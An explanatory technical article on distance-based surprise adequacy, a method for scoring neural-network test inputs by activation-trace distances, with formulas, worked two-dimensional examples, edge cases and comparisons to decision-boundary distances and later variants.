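# Distance-based surprise adequacy: scoring test inputs by their nearest neighbours in a neural network's activations

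## What does it mean for a test input to surprise a neural network?

Software testers use distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) to score a single input to a neural network that sorts inputs into classes. The score rises as the network's internal response to that input gets farther from its responses to the training examples. In outline, DSA takes the distance from the input to the nearest training example of the class that the network predicts, and divides it by the distance from that example to the nearest training example of any other class. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) introduced DSA and the broader notion of surprise adequacy. *ADEPT* (2026), a tool that gathers several ways of judging a test set for a neural network, includes DSA.

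### Classifiers, activations and neighbours

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 for images of handwritten digits. The classifiers covered here are deep neural networks, which consist of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, weights them, applies a fixed function and outputs one number, called its activation. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that separates faces from cars. Its first layers extract edges and colours from raw pixels, and its last few identify noses, eyes, wheels and headlights, which determine the label.

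A training procedure adjusts the network's weights until its outputs agree, as far as possible, with the labels on a large collection of examples, the training set. A separate collection, the test set, plays no part in training and shows how well the network does on new inputs. Kim, Feldt and Yoo trained a small network on 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on 10,000 others. It classified 99.31% of them correctly and got 69 wrong.

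An input's activation trace is the list of activations, in a fixed order, that a chosen set of neurons produces when the network processes that input. The MNIST network has 320 neurons by its makers' count, so a trace over all of them has 320 numbers. Testers often use a single layer instead. A trace is a point in a space with one dimension per chosen neuron, and the distance between two traces $a$ and $b$ is usually the Euclidean distance $\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$. For example, the traces (1, 2) and (4, 6) are 5 apart. Nearest-neighbour search compares a new trace with every stored one and keeps the closest, or the $k$ closest.

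The network's final layer produces one raw number $v_i$ for each class. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1, $p_i = e^{v_i} / \sum_j e^{v_j}$, which testers read as probabilities. The class with the largest $p_i$ is the prediction, and that $p_i$ is the softmax confidence. In a two-class example from *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019), an output of (0.9, 0.1) is a confident prediction of the first class, while (0.5, 0.5) favours neither. Softmax confidence needs no training data and takes very little computation once the network has run, so a more elaborate score is worth using only if it has some advantage over it.

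### Why testers want a score for each input

Running a trained network on a new input is easy, but checking its answer is harder because somebody has to supply the correct label. Data from a deployed system usually arrive without labels, as Weiss and Tonella (2022) point out in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*.

In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) worked with the carmaker Hyundai and used Google's public rates to estimate the cost of labelling. The network in their study assigns a class to every pixel of a road scene, so a human labeller has to colour in each object. An image typically holds five to ten such segments, three people label each one for reliability, and each segment costs about 0.87 dollars per person. At 24 images a second, labelling one second of driving video costs roughly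 300 to 600 dollars. In other fields, labelling requires expertise. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, note that checking whether a model has correctly flagged a vulnerability in code may take a security analyst.

A tester who has ten thousand unlabelled inputs but can afford to label only five hundred wants a sensible way to rank them, so each input needs its own score.

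Early measures of test quality for neural networks did not measure surprise. Pei and colleagues adapted the idea of code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests executes. Code coverage itself is nearly useless for neural networks, because in most of the systems they examined, one randomly picked input executed all of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. They instead proposed neuron coverage, which counts the neurons that a set of test inputs pushes above some threshold.

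Counting activated neurons works somewhat for a set of inputs, but it is much less informative for a single input. With the threshold at 0.5, an activation of 0.51 and an activation of 50 count the same. Some inputs also naturally activate more neurons than others, so a higher count does not make an input a better test. Refinements of the idea have the same problem. One variant divides the range of activations that each neuron showed in training into $k$ sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. A single input can reach only one section per neuron, so almost every input scores $1/k$. Another variant counts the neurons that rank among the $k$ most active in their layer, but Feng and colleagues observe that every input then gets exactly the same score. On that variant, about 1% of a test set is enough to reach the highest coverage that the whole set can achieve, after which the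 measure cannot rank the other 99%.

### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo used the activations without the counting. They started from the premise that a network is more likely to fail on inputs unlike those in its training set, so a new test input should be judged against that set. They presented the work at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in Montreal in May 2019.

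The basic procedure is the same for every formula. The tester first runs every training example through the network and stores its activation trace, then runs the new input, records its trace and predicted class, and measures how far the trace differs from the stored ones. For a classifier, the comparison is mainly with training examples of the predicted class, because an image can be a very unusual 4 without being unusual for the training set as a whole. "Surprise" is the name for this measured difference, not for a reaction inside the network.

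In software testing, an adequacy criterion is a standard for deciding whether tests are good enough. Surprise adequacy is founded on the principle that a good test input should be "sufficiently but not overtly surprising" compared with the training data. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023), in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, explain that very familiar inputs are unlikely to expose a fault, while very strange ones may waste effort on cases that will never come up. For example, a photograph of a traffic sign would surprise a classifier of animal photographs, but few people need to know how it would classify the sign.

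On this principle, the input with the highest score is not necessarily the best test. The original proposal was that a test set should have a spread of scores, measured by dividing the range of surprise, up to a chosen ceiling, into equal buckets and calculating the share of buckets that the set fills. Weiss and Tonella, among other things, used the same score to rank inputs from most to least surprising, which ignores the requirement that inputs be "not overtly" surprising.

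A companion measure to DSA, likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA), estimates the density of training traces around the new input's trace. The score is the negative logarithm of that density, so an input in a sparse region scores high. Unlike DSA, LSA also suits networks that predict a quantity, such as a steering angle, instead of a class.

*A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) lists three ways people have since used surprise adequacy: to judge how strong a test suite is, to find inputs that the training data represent poorly, and to choose examples for retraining.

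### Unusual inputs, and two ways to grade a score

Two kinds of unusual input recur in the experiments. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the network's training data. It may belong to a class the network has no label for, such as a frog shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, or show a familiar object under unfamiliar conditions, such as a street in fog. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make the network make a mistake.

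Researchers evaluate a score by checking how well it sorts inputs whose status they already know. Google defines ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, as the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Suppose a score ranks ten images from most to least suspicious, and the positive cases, the images the network misclassified, come first and third. Of the 16 possible pairs of a misclassified and a correctly classified image, 15 have the misclassified image ranked higher, so ROC-AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94.

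APFD, the average percentage of faults detected, grades the ordering as a tester would experience it, by how early the mistakes turn up. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, give the formula

$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{TF_1 + TF_2 + \dots + TF_M}{NM} + \frac{1}{2N},$$

where $N$ is the number of inputs, $M$ the number that the network misclassifies, and $TF_i$ the position of the $i$-th misclassified input in the ordering. For the same ten images, APFD is $1 - 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85$. A random order averages 0.5.

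The highest possible APFD, however, depends on how often the network errs. A perfect ordering reaches only $1 - M/2N$, which is 0.90 in the example, so APFD values from networks with different error rates are not directly comparable. When the positive cases are the misclassified inputs and no scores tie, APFD and AUC carry the same information on different scales. With $r = M/N$, APFD equals $1 - r/2 - (1-r)(1-\text{AUC})$.

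Studies that report ROC-AUC can define a positive case differently. One may use misclassified inputs, another adversarial examples, and a third images from a different dataset. A score can do very well on one of these and poorly on another.

### Unfamiliar, near a boundary, or wrong

A score like DSA might reflect any of three properties. The input may be unlike the training examples. It may lie close to a class boundary, where a small change would switch the network's prediction to another class. Or the network may have misclassified it. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs as two related problems, each needing its own tests. The three properties overlap, but any of them can occur without the others.

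A network can classify unfamiliar inputs correctly and familiar ones incorrectly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. There is no clear point in that series at which the images stop being "in distribution". A monitor that rejected all the images at a factor of 2 as unfamiliar would discard mostly correct predictions. The network also misclassifies some of the original images, and a monitor that looks only for unfamiliarity will miss those errors.

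Being close to a decision boundary is also different from being unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier of cats and dogs may label an airplane with great confidence if the airplane happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs. The airplane is unfamiliar and its label is wrong, but it is far from the boundary. Li, Chen and colleagues show the difference on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points. A score based on competition between the classes gave low uncertainty to points far from the boundary, even those well outside the training data, while a score based on distance from the training data underestimated the risk in the gap between the crescents.

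An ambiguous input is one that an expert could fairly label in more than one way, such as a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9. Ambiguity is a property of the input itself, so an input can lie near a particular network's decision boundary without being ambiguous. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, examined the 300 MNIST test images for which a classifier's softmax probabilities were most evenly spread, and judged only 18 of them possibly ambiguous. They also compared 16 methods for detecting risky inputs and found that the methods best at detecting ambiguity did worse on out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs, and vice versa.

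A score computed from activations can also miss inputs that a person would plainly see as new, because what counts as unfamiliar depends on what the network represents. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' activations largely overlapped with the cats', because nothing in training had required the network to tell the two apart. A standard distance-based detector separated the dogs from the trained classes with a ROC-AUC of just 0.537.

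Which property a tester needs depends on the job. A tester looking for faults wants inputs that the network gets wrong, while someone choosing data for retraining, Weiss and Tonella note, mainly wants inputs that the training set represents poorly, whether or not the network gets them right. The difference can also affect how a single input should be handled. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella imagine a cancer classifier that receives an ultrasound image showing an implant of a kind that is rare in the training data. A human expert can label that image, and it is worth adding to the training set. If the image instead contains too little information to settle the diagnosis, the useful output is a probability that reflects the uncertainty, which more training data will not remove.

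Kim, Feldt and Yoo connected surprise with all three properties in their original paper. They defined it as novelty relative to the training data, which is unfamiliarity. They wrote that the distances in DSA give a sense of how close an input is to the class boundary, and they expected more surprising inputs to be harder to classify correctly. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the claim about the class boundary depends heavily on which points DSA measures distances between.

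## How is the score calculated?

The first of the two distances in DSA is measured from the test input's activation trace to a training trace, and the second from that training trace.

The preparation happens once, after training has finished. Alongside each training example's trace, the tester stores the class that the network predicts for that example. Scoring a new input $x$ then takes five steps:

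1. Run $x$ through the network and record its trace $\alpha(x)$ and its predicted class $D(x)$.
2. Among the training examples with the same predicted class, find the one whose trace is nearest to $\alpha(x)$. This is the reference point, $x_a$.
3. Measure the distance between those two traces. This is the own-class distance, $dist_a$.
4. Starting from the reference point, find the nearest trace among the training examples with any other predicted class. The distance to it is the other-class distance, $dist_b$.
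5. Divide $dist_a$ by $dist_b$.

With $T$ for the training set and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ for Euclidean length, the formulas that Kim and colleagues gave in 2018 come to this:

$$x_a = \underset{t \in T,\; D(t) = D(x)}{\operatorname{argmin}} \lVert \alpha(x) - \alpha(t) \rVert, \qquad dist_a = \lVert \alpha(x) - \alpha(x_a) \rVert$$

$$dist_b = \min_{t \in T,\; D(t) \neq D(x)} \lVert \alpha(x_a) - \alpha(t) \rVert, \qquad \text{DSA}(x) = \frac{dist_a}{dist_b}$$

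"Argmin" means the training example that makes the distance smallest, as opposed to the smallest distance itself. In pseudocode:

```
# once, after training
for each training example t:
    trace[t] = activations of the chosen neurons on t
    pred[t]  = class the network predicts for t

# for each test input x
a = activations of the chosen neurons on x
c = class the network predicts for x
x_a    = the t with pred[t] == c that has the smallest distance(a, trace[t])
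dist_a = distance(a, trace[x_a])
dist_b = smallest distance(trace[x_a], trace[t]) over all t with pred[t] != c
return dist_a / dist_b
```

The test input affects $dist_b$ only by determining which training example becomes the reference point, $x_a$. A program can therefore compute $dist_b$ once for every training example and look it up when needed, although it still has to search for $x_a$ for each test input.

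A distance of 3 may be large in one layer and trivial in another, and within a layer some classes lie much closer to their neighbours than others do. To account for this, dividing by $dist_b$ expresses the own-class distance as a multiple of the gap between the reference point and the nearest rival class. If every activation in the layer were ten times larger, the score would stay the same. Kim and colleagues noted that there are other ways to compare the two distances, chose the ratio because it is simple, and left more complicated versions to later work.

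The ratio has no upper limit, so Kim and colleagues had to choose a ceiling by hand when they used the score to measure coverage. They set it at 2.0 for both MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2018, and used ceilings between 2.0 and 3.2 for four image datasets in their 2023 article. These ceilings show roughly the range in which they wanted to tell scores apart.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the chosen layer has two neurons, so each trace is a point on a plane. The training set has four examples. The network predicts class A for two of them, with traces (0, 0) and (0, 3), and class B for the other two, with traces (4, 0) and (5, 1).

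A test input $x_1$ produces the trace (1, 0), and the network predicts A. Its distance to (0, 0) is 1 and its distance to (0, 3) is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16, so the reference point is the example at (0, 0) and $dist_a$ is 1. From (0, 0), the distance to (4, 0) is 4 and the distance to (5, 1) is $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.10, so $dist_b$ is 4. The score is 1/4, or 0.25. DSA does not use the distances from $x_1$ itself to the two class B traces, which are 3 and about 4.12.

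Three more test inputs, all with predicted class A, have the same reference point:

| Input | Trace | Distance to (0, 0) | Distance to (0, 3) | $dist_a$ | $dist_b$ | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | 1 | 3.16 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| $x_2$ | (−1, 0) | 1 | 3.16 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| $x_3$ | (−40, 0) | 40 | 40.11 | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| $x_4$ | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 | 3.91 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.625 |

Since $dist_b$ is the same for every input, each score is proportional to the input's distance from (0, 0), whether the input lies towards class B, like $x_1$, or away from it, like $x_2$. With a ceiling of 2.0, $x_3$'s score would be too high to count towards coverage.

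The network predicts A for $x_4$ even though $x_4$ is 1.5 from the nearest class B trace and 2.5 from the nearest class A trace. This can happen because the network does not classify by nearest neighbour. Its remaining layers compute the prediction from the trace, and the resulting boundary between two classes need not lie halfway between the training examples.

### Predicted classes, not true labels

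The conditions $D(t) = D(x)$ and $D(t) \neq D(x)$ compare the classes that the network predicts. The test input's true label is not yet known, so only its predicted class can be used. Training examples also have labels assigned by people, which may differ from the predictions, but the definition uses the predicted class for them too. This fits the aim of comparing how the network behaves on a new input with how it behaves on the training data.

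The difference between predicted and true labels matters wherever the network gets a training example wrong. For example, suppose a fifth training example has the trace (2, 0) and the true label B, but the network predicts A. The definition groups examples by predicted label, so the new example joins class A and becomes the reference point for $x_4$, at a distance of 0.5. The nearest class B trace to it is (4, 0), at a distance of 2, so the DSA of $x_4$ falls from 0.625 to 0.25. If the tester grouped by true labels instead, the new example would join class B. The reference point for $x_4$ would still be (0, 0), at a distance of 2.5, but the nearest class B trace to that point would now be (2, 0), at a distance of 2, so the DSA would rise from 0.625 to 1.25.

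The network's mistakes on the training set therefore make similar test inputs look more familiar. If $x_4$ is really a B too, DSA gives it a low score even though the network has already misclassified a similar training input. Grouping by prediction helps when a training label is wrong. If someone labelled a clear 4 as a 9 but the network still predicts 4, the image's trace is correctly grouped with those of the other 4s.

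The two groupings differ more often when the network misclassifies more of its training examples. An accurate digit classifier probably misclassifies few of them. A network like the one Kim and colleagues trained in 2023 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, could misclassify many. That network got only 50.54% of the test images right, though test accuracy does not show how well a network fits its training set.

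*Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) states explicitly that both neighbours are chosen by predicted class, as does the formula in the 2021 review by Weiss and colleagues. Prose descriptions are often vague about this. Weiss and Tonella, for example, write only of the closest training trace "of the same class".

The released software also suggests that DSA groups inputs by predicted class rather than true label. The guide to the code that Kim, Feldt and Yoo published with their original paper lists a folder for activation traces and "prediction arrays". Weiss and colleagues rewrote the program to make it faster and found their version functionally equivalent to the original when they tested it. The *Surprise Adequacy* documentation page for dnn-tip, a later software library, shows a DSA function that takes traces and predictions for both the training and test inputs, but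 no true labels. All three versions agree with the printed formula, though they are not three independent confirmations because dnn-tip's version builds partly on the rewrite by Weiss and colleagues.

By default, the original program divides the range of scores into 1,000 buckets with an upper bound of 2,000, the bound the 2018 paper used for LSA on MNIST. For DSA, the paper used 2.0. A tester who computes DSA coverage without changing the default gets buckets about 2 units wide, and nearly every score falls into the first one.

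Some papers also give a different formula under the same name. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019) groups the training examples by predicted class but measures both distances from the test input. With this formula, $x_1$ scores 1/3 instead of 1/4, because its own distance to class B is 3. *Corner Case Data Description and Detection* (Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues, 2021) proposes this change, called DSA1, as the first of three modifications to DSA. The variant can rank inputs differently from the original, so DSA results from two papers are comparable only if both used the same denominator.

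### Edge cases

A test input identical to a training example scores exactly 0. Both produce the same trace and the same prediction, so the training example becomes the test input's reference point and $dist_a$ is 0. (Dropout layers, which switch off neurons at random during training, could make the traces differ, but they are normally inactive when the network makes predictions.) The score is 0 even if the prediction is wrong. The input also adds nothing to coverage, because the lowest bucket in Kim and colleagues' definition starts just above 0.

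Near-copies in the training set are a more practical problem. Ouyang and colleagues were looking for corner cases, meaning inputs that the network misclassifies or would misclassify after a small change. If such an input has one almost identical neighbour in the training set, $dist_a$ is close to 0 and the input looks familiar, even if the two are unlike anything else in the set. Their other two modifications therefore replace the single neighbours with averages, either of a whole class or of a small neighbourhood.

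Weiss and colleagues similarly object that DSA is sensitive to noise, because one stray training example gives a low score to every input close to it. They suggest computing DSA without the training examples that LSA rates as most surprising. Whether the low score is a mistake depends on what the tester wants to know. The input is familiar in the sense that the training set contained something very like it, but a single example may have had little influence on what the network learned.

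The score can also jump when the reference point changes. In the original example with four training traces, a test input at (1, 1.5) with predicted class A is equally far, about 1.80, from (0, 0) and (0, 3). The first has a $dist_b$ of 4 and the second a $dist_b$ of 5, so the score is 0.45 or 0.36 depending on which one the program picks. The formula does not specify which to use. Exact ties are unlikely with real activations, but two almost identical inputs on either side of the line $y = 1.5$ will still get scores of about 0.45 and 0.36.

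Thinning out the training set by removing near-duplicates can change DSA considerably, although Weiss and colleagues argue that the change should be slight. They reason that if two training examples of the same predicted class have traces less than some small $\epsilon$ apart, removing one of them lengthens the distance from any other input to its nearest training trace by at most $\epsilon$. This bound holds for $dist_a$ but not for $dist_b$, because the nearest remaining trace may belong to a third example elsewhere in the class, which may be much closer to or farther from the nearest trace of another class. Removing exact duplicates does not change DSA.

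If the reference point has the same trace as a training example of another class, $dist_b$ is 0, so the ratio is infinite when $dist_a$ is positive and undefined when $dist_a$ is also 0. This is unlikely when training examples are grouped by predicted class. In a network whose layers form a single chain, the activations of one complete layer determine the prediction, so two inputs with identical traces in that layer must get the same predicted class. Traces can match across classes only if they leave out some of the layer's neurons, if some connections bypass the layer, or if rounding removes a small difference. Grouping by true label would make a zero denominator more likely, since two copies of one image with conflicting labels would be enough to cause it. The definition has no rule for a zero denominator, so a tester has to add one, for example by treating the input as maximally surprising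 when $dist_a$ is positive and flagging it for inspection when both distances are 0.

DSA has no value when the network predicts a class for a test input that it predicted for none of the stored training examples, because no example can serve as the reference point. Training examples whose true label is that class don't help, since they are grouped under whatever the network predicted for them. A class may be missing because it is rare and the network has barely learned it, or because the tester saved time by storing only a sample of the training traces and the sample contains none from that class. Giving such an input the highest score seems reasonable, since its predicted class is absent from the stored examples, but this is a convention and does not follow from the formula. If the network instead predicts the same class for every training example, a reference point exists but there is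 no other class to measure to.

### Why DSA is only for classification

Kim and colleagues also tested two regression networks (networks that predict a quantity), Dave-2 and Chauffeur, which estimate the angle of a car's steering wheel from camera images. They computed LSA, but not DSA, for these networks.

The score requires classes, partly because the algorithm finds a reference point in the input's own class and then measures the distance from it to another class. Without classes, a tester could use the distance to the nearest training trace and leave out the division. Kim and colleagues argue that this would be unreliable, because a trace that is far from that of another training input "may still be located in crowded parts" of the space.

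That argument is clearly right about an arbitrary training example, since a point in the middle of a dense cloud is far from many of the points at its edge. It is less obvious for the nearest one. If the nearest training trace is 5 units away, there are no training traces within 5 units. But hundreds might lie between 5 and 6 units away, which is quite possible in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and if training traces in that region are usually 5 units apart, the input is not unusual. In a classifier, $dist_b$ provides a scale for judging whether 5 is large, which a bare distance in a regression network lacks.

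A tester could create classes by dividing the steering angles into ranges such as "left", "straight" and "right". But the scores would depend on where the ranges were divided, and two nearly identical angles on either side of a boundary would count as different classes. In 2023 Kim and colleagues instead applied a third score, based on the Mahalanobis distance, to the steering networks. This score needs no classes because it measures how far a trace lies from the average training trace, taking into account how much the activations vary and how they vary together.

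## Does a high score mean that an input is near a class boundary?

The idea that DSA measures closeness to a class boundary comes from a short passage in the 2018 paper. Kim and colleagues propose that, in classification, "inputs that are closer to class boundaries are more surprising" and add more to the diversity of a test set. Comparing $dist_a$ with $dist_b$ is meant to capture that closeness. They illustrate this with a drawing of two classes and two new inputs, and judge the input with the larger ratio to be more surprising. In the caption, however, they describe this input as farther from its own class, and such an input is not necessarily nearer to the other class.

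Their experiments did not measure how far inputs were from a class boundary. They tested other properties of the score, such as whether the network misclassifies surprising inputs more often and whether adversarial examples get high scores.

Later papers often repeat the rationale as a description of what DSA does. *MetaSel* (2025), a method for choosing tests for fine-tuned networks, says that DSA prioritizes inputs near decision boundaries, and *TEASMA* (2023), a method for judging whether a test set is good enough, gives much the same reason for using DSA on classifiers. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), however, left it to further research whether surprise could approximate a model's boundaries. *ADEPT* treats surprise and boundary coverage as different properties, and offers both DSA and deep boundary coverage, which measures how well a test set covers the network's decision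 boundaries.

### Two ways to get a high score

DSA is a fraction, so it can be high because $dist_a$ is large or because $dist_b$ is small. An input scores 2 if it is 8 units from its reference point and that point is 4 units from the nearest example of another class. It would also score 2 if those distances were 0.2 and 0.1 units.

The second input must be close to a boundary. The network predicts one class at the reference point and a different class at that point's nearest neighbour from another class, so the prediction must change somewhere on the straight line between the two traces. (This assumes that the trace covers a complete layer that determines the prediction.) The reference point is therefore at most $dist_b$ from a boundary, and the test input is at most $dist_a + dist_b$ from one. That sum is 0.3 for the second input but 12 for the first, so the first could be near a boundary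 or far from one. DSA keeps only the ratio of the two distances, so a tester who wants to know why an input scored high should save both distances.

The score also doesn't depend on an input's direction from its reference point, so moving the input in a circle around that point doesn't change its score, as long as the reference point stays the same. In the two-dimensional example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both score 0.25, although they are 3 and 5 units from the nearest class B trace. The input $x_3$ has by far the highest score of the four, although it is 44 units from class B. Its position is very unusual for class A, but doesn't suggest that it might belong to class B.

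This matters more with hundreds of neurons than with two, because in hundreds of dimensions a step in a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the direction of any particular class. An input can therefore move far from its reference point without getting much closer to another class.

An input can also be near a boundary and have a low score. Suppose the boundary between A and B is the vertical line where the first activation equals 3, and the training set also includes an example at (2.8, 0), which the network classifies as A. A test input at (2.9, 0) is 0.1 from the boundary, but it is also 0.1 from the new training example, whose nearest class B trace is 1.2 away. Its DSA is therefore 0.1/1.2, or about 0.08, which is lower than for any of the four original inputs. A large training set is quite likely to contain some examples near a boundary, and they give similar test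 inputs low scores.

Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, list inputs near a decision boundary and inputs in sparse regions far from the training data as two groups, both useful for testing. But they then describe DSA as finding inputs away from the training data, "specifically, near the decision boundary", which merges the two groups. They also object that DSA cannot distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones, citing a drawing in which a correctly classified input and a misclassified one have about the same ratio. The drawing shows that this can happen, but not how often, and a score can still help find mistakes even if some correct and incorrect inputs get the same score.

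### Measuring the distance to the real boundary

For one layer, a tester can calculate the distance to the network's own boundary exactly. In the last hidden layer, let $z$ be the activation trace. A standard output layer gives each class $c$ a raw number $v_c = w_c \cdot z + b_c$, where $w_c$ is a list of weights, one per neuron, and $b_c$ is a constant. The network predicts the class with the largest number. The boundary between the predicted class $m$ and another class $c$ is where $v_m = v_c$, which is a flat surface because both numbers are linear in $z$. The shortest way to it runs at right angles to the surface, and each unit of distance along that path reduces the gap $v_m - v_c$ by $\lVert w_m - w_c \rVert$. The distance is therefore

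$$d(z, c) = \frac{v_m - v_c}{\lVert w_m - w_c \rVert}.$$

Liu and Qin (2023) showed in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* that, with more than two classes, this formula gives only a lower bound on how far the input must move before the network predicts $c$. The input may have to move farther because a third class may occupy the space just beyond the surface. For the nearest surface the formula is exact, because the input reaches no other surface first, so the smallest $d(z, c)$ over all the other classes is the true distance, in that layer, to the nearest point where the prediction changes.

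The calculation uses the network's outputs, which have already been computed, and its weights, which are the same for every input. It needs no training traces. Liu and Qin found that a CIFAR-10 classifier took 0.53 milliseconds per image both with and without the distance calculation, while finding the distance by repeated optimisation took 992.2 milliseconds. The two methods' results differed by less than 1.5%. A tester who wants inputs near a boundary in the last hidden layer can measure that distance directly, with almost no extra computing time.

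Suppose that the example's two neurons form the last hidden layer and that the output layer computes $v_A = 3 - z_1$ and $v_B = z_1 - 3$, where $z_1$ is the first activation. The boundary is then at $z_1 = 3$. For $x_1$, the outputs are 2 and −2 and the weight vectors are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so the formula gives a distance of 4/2, or 2. The distances for $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are 4, 43 and 0.5. The input with the highest DSA, $x_3$, is the farthest from the boundary, and DSA does not distinguish $x_1$ from $x_2$, although $x_2$ is twice as far from the boundary.

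The formula for $dist_b$ does not include the weights. If training moved the boundary from 3 to 2.6 without moving any traces or changing any predictions, every DSA would stay the same, but $x_4$ would go from 0.5 to 0.1 units from the boundary. $dist_b$ gives only an upper limit on how far the reference point is from a boundary. Here the reference point is 3 units away and $dist_b$ is 4.

Liu and Qin compared CIFAR-10 test images with unfamiliar images, photographs of house numbers that the classifier had no labels for. Their results give some support to the intuition behind DSA, because the unfamiliar images were on average closer to the class boundaries. But among both familiar and unfamiliar images, those farther from the average training trace were also farther from the boundaries. An unfamiliar image far from that average could therefore be as far from a boundary as a familiar image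 nearer the average.

They explain the second pattern with a simplified model in which the classes are equally spaced round clouds of points and every boundary passes through the overall average. In that model, doubling a point's distance from the average while keeping its direction the same also doubles its distance to the nearest boundary. Real networks are less symmetrical, but the example's $x_3$ behaves roughly this way.

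Liu and Qin correct for this by dividing each boundary distance by the input's distance from the average training trace, then averaging over all the classes the network did not predict. They tested the method on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by trying to separate ordinary test images from four sets of out-of-distribution images. Average boundary distance alone gave ROC-AUC values between 0.831 and 0.905, and dividing by the distance from the average trace raised them to between 0.843 and 0.937. Distance from the average trace alone gave 0.42 to 0.59, about as good as guessing. Averaging over all the boundaries also worked better than using only the nearest one. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) includes the method, with the same formula, among the detectors it compares.

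These distances are all between activations. An image can also be near a boundary in the sense that a small change to its pixels would switch the label. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, compared the two senses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Computing the smallest change that switches the label exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so they estimated it for all 10,000 test images with an attack that searches for it. To measure nearness in activation space, they used the gap between the two largest output numbers, which is proportional to the boundary distance if all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart.

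In most of these networks the two measures ranked images similarly, with a correlation of up to 0.86, but in two networks the correlation was clearly weaker. The result does not hold for ordinary networks. An attacker can change the label these networks give to almost any image with a tiny alteration, so nearly every image is close to a boundary in pixel space. The formula also applies only to the last hidden layer. Testers can compute DSA in an earlier layer, but the boundary there is generally curved because more non-linear layers lie between the trace and the output.

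### Ouyang and colleagues' variants

Ouyang and colleagues also wanted to find inputs near class boundaries, but thought that the original formula did this badly. Their fullest account is *Improved Surprise Adequacy Tools for Corner Case Data Description and Detection* (2021). They made three changes to DSA, each meant to fix a weakness in the previous version.

They object first that $dist_b$ describes the reference point. To decide whether an input is a corner case (misclassified, or nearly so), they argue, its own position relative to all the classes matters more. DSA1 therefore measures both distances from the test input:

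$$\text{DSA1}(x) = \frac{\lVert \alpha(x) - \alpha(x_a) \rVert}{\lVert \alpha(x) - \alpha(x_b) \rVert},$$

where $x_b$ is now the training example of another class nearest to $x$ itself. Ma and colleagues, who call this formula DSA, describe surprising inputs as those closer to other classes and farther from their own, which fits it much better than the original. a small constant to the denominator so that it can never be zero.

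DSA1 still gives a low score to a corner case that closely resembles a training example. DSA2 avoids this by dividing the input's distance from the centre of its own class by its distance from the centre of $x_b$'s class. The centre of $x_b$'s class may not be the nearest one, since a spread-out class can have one example close to the input and its centre far away.

Class centres remove the influence of single examples but also lose local detail, such as the shape of the class near the input. They note that this is a particular problem when the data are unbalanced. DSA3 is a compromise that uses the centres of small neighbourhoods around $x_a$ and $x_b$. Each neighbourhood contains either all the examples of the class within a fixed radius or a fixed number of the nearest ones. In their experiments they used the second kind, with 20 neighbours as the example. For both DSA2 and DSA3, the printed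 formulas average the inputs and then take the trace of the average. Averaging the traces would be more natural, because the pixel average of several thousand digits is a blurred image that was not in the training data.

In the two-dimensional example, the class centres are (0, 1.5) and (4.5, 0.5). With only two training examples per class, DSA3 with two neighbours is the same as DSA2. The inputs below are in order of their distance to the boundary at $z_1 = 3$:

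| Input | Distance to boundary | Softmax confidence | DSA | DSA1 | DSA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_4$ | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.625 | 1.67 | 1.41 |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| $x_2$ | 4 | over 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| $x_3$ | 43 | over 0.99 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

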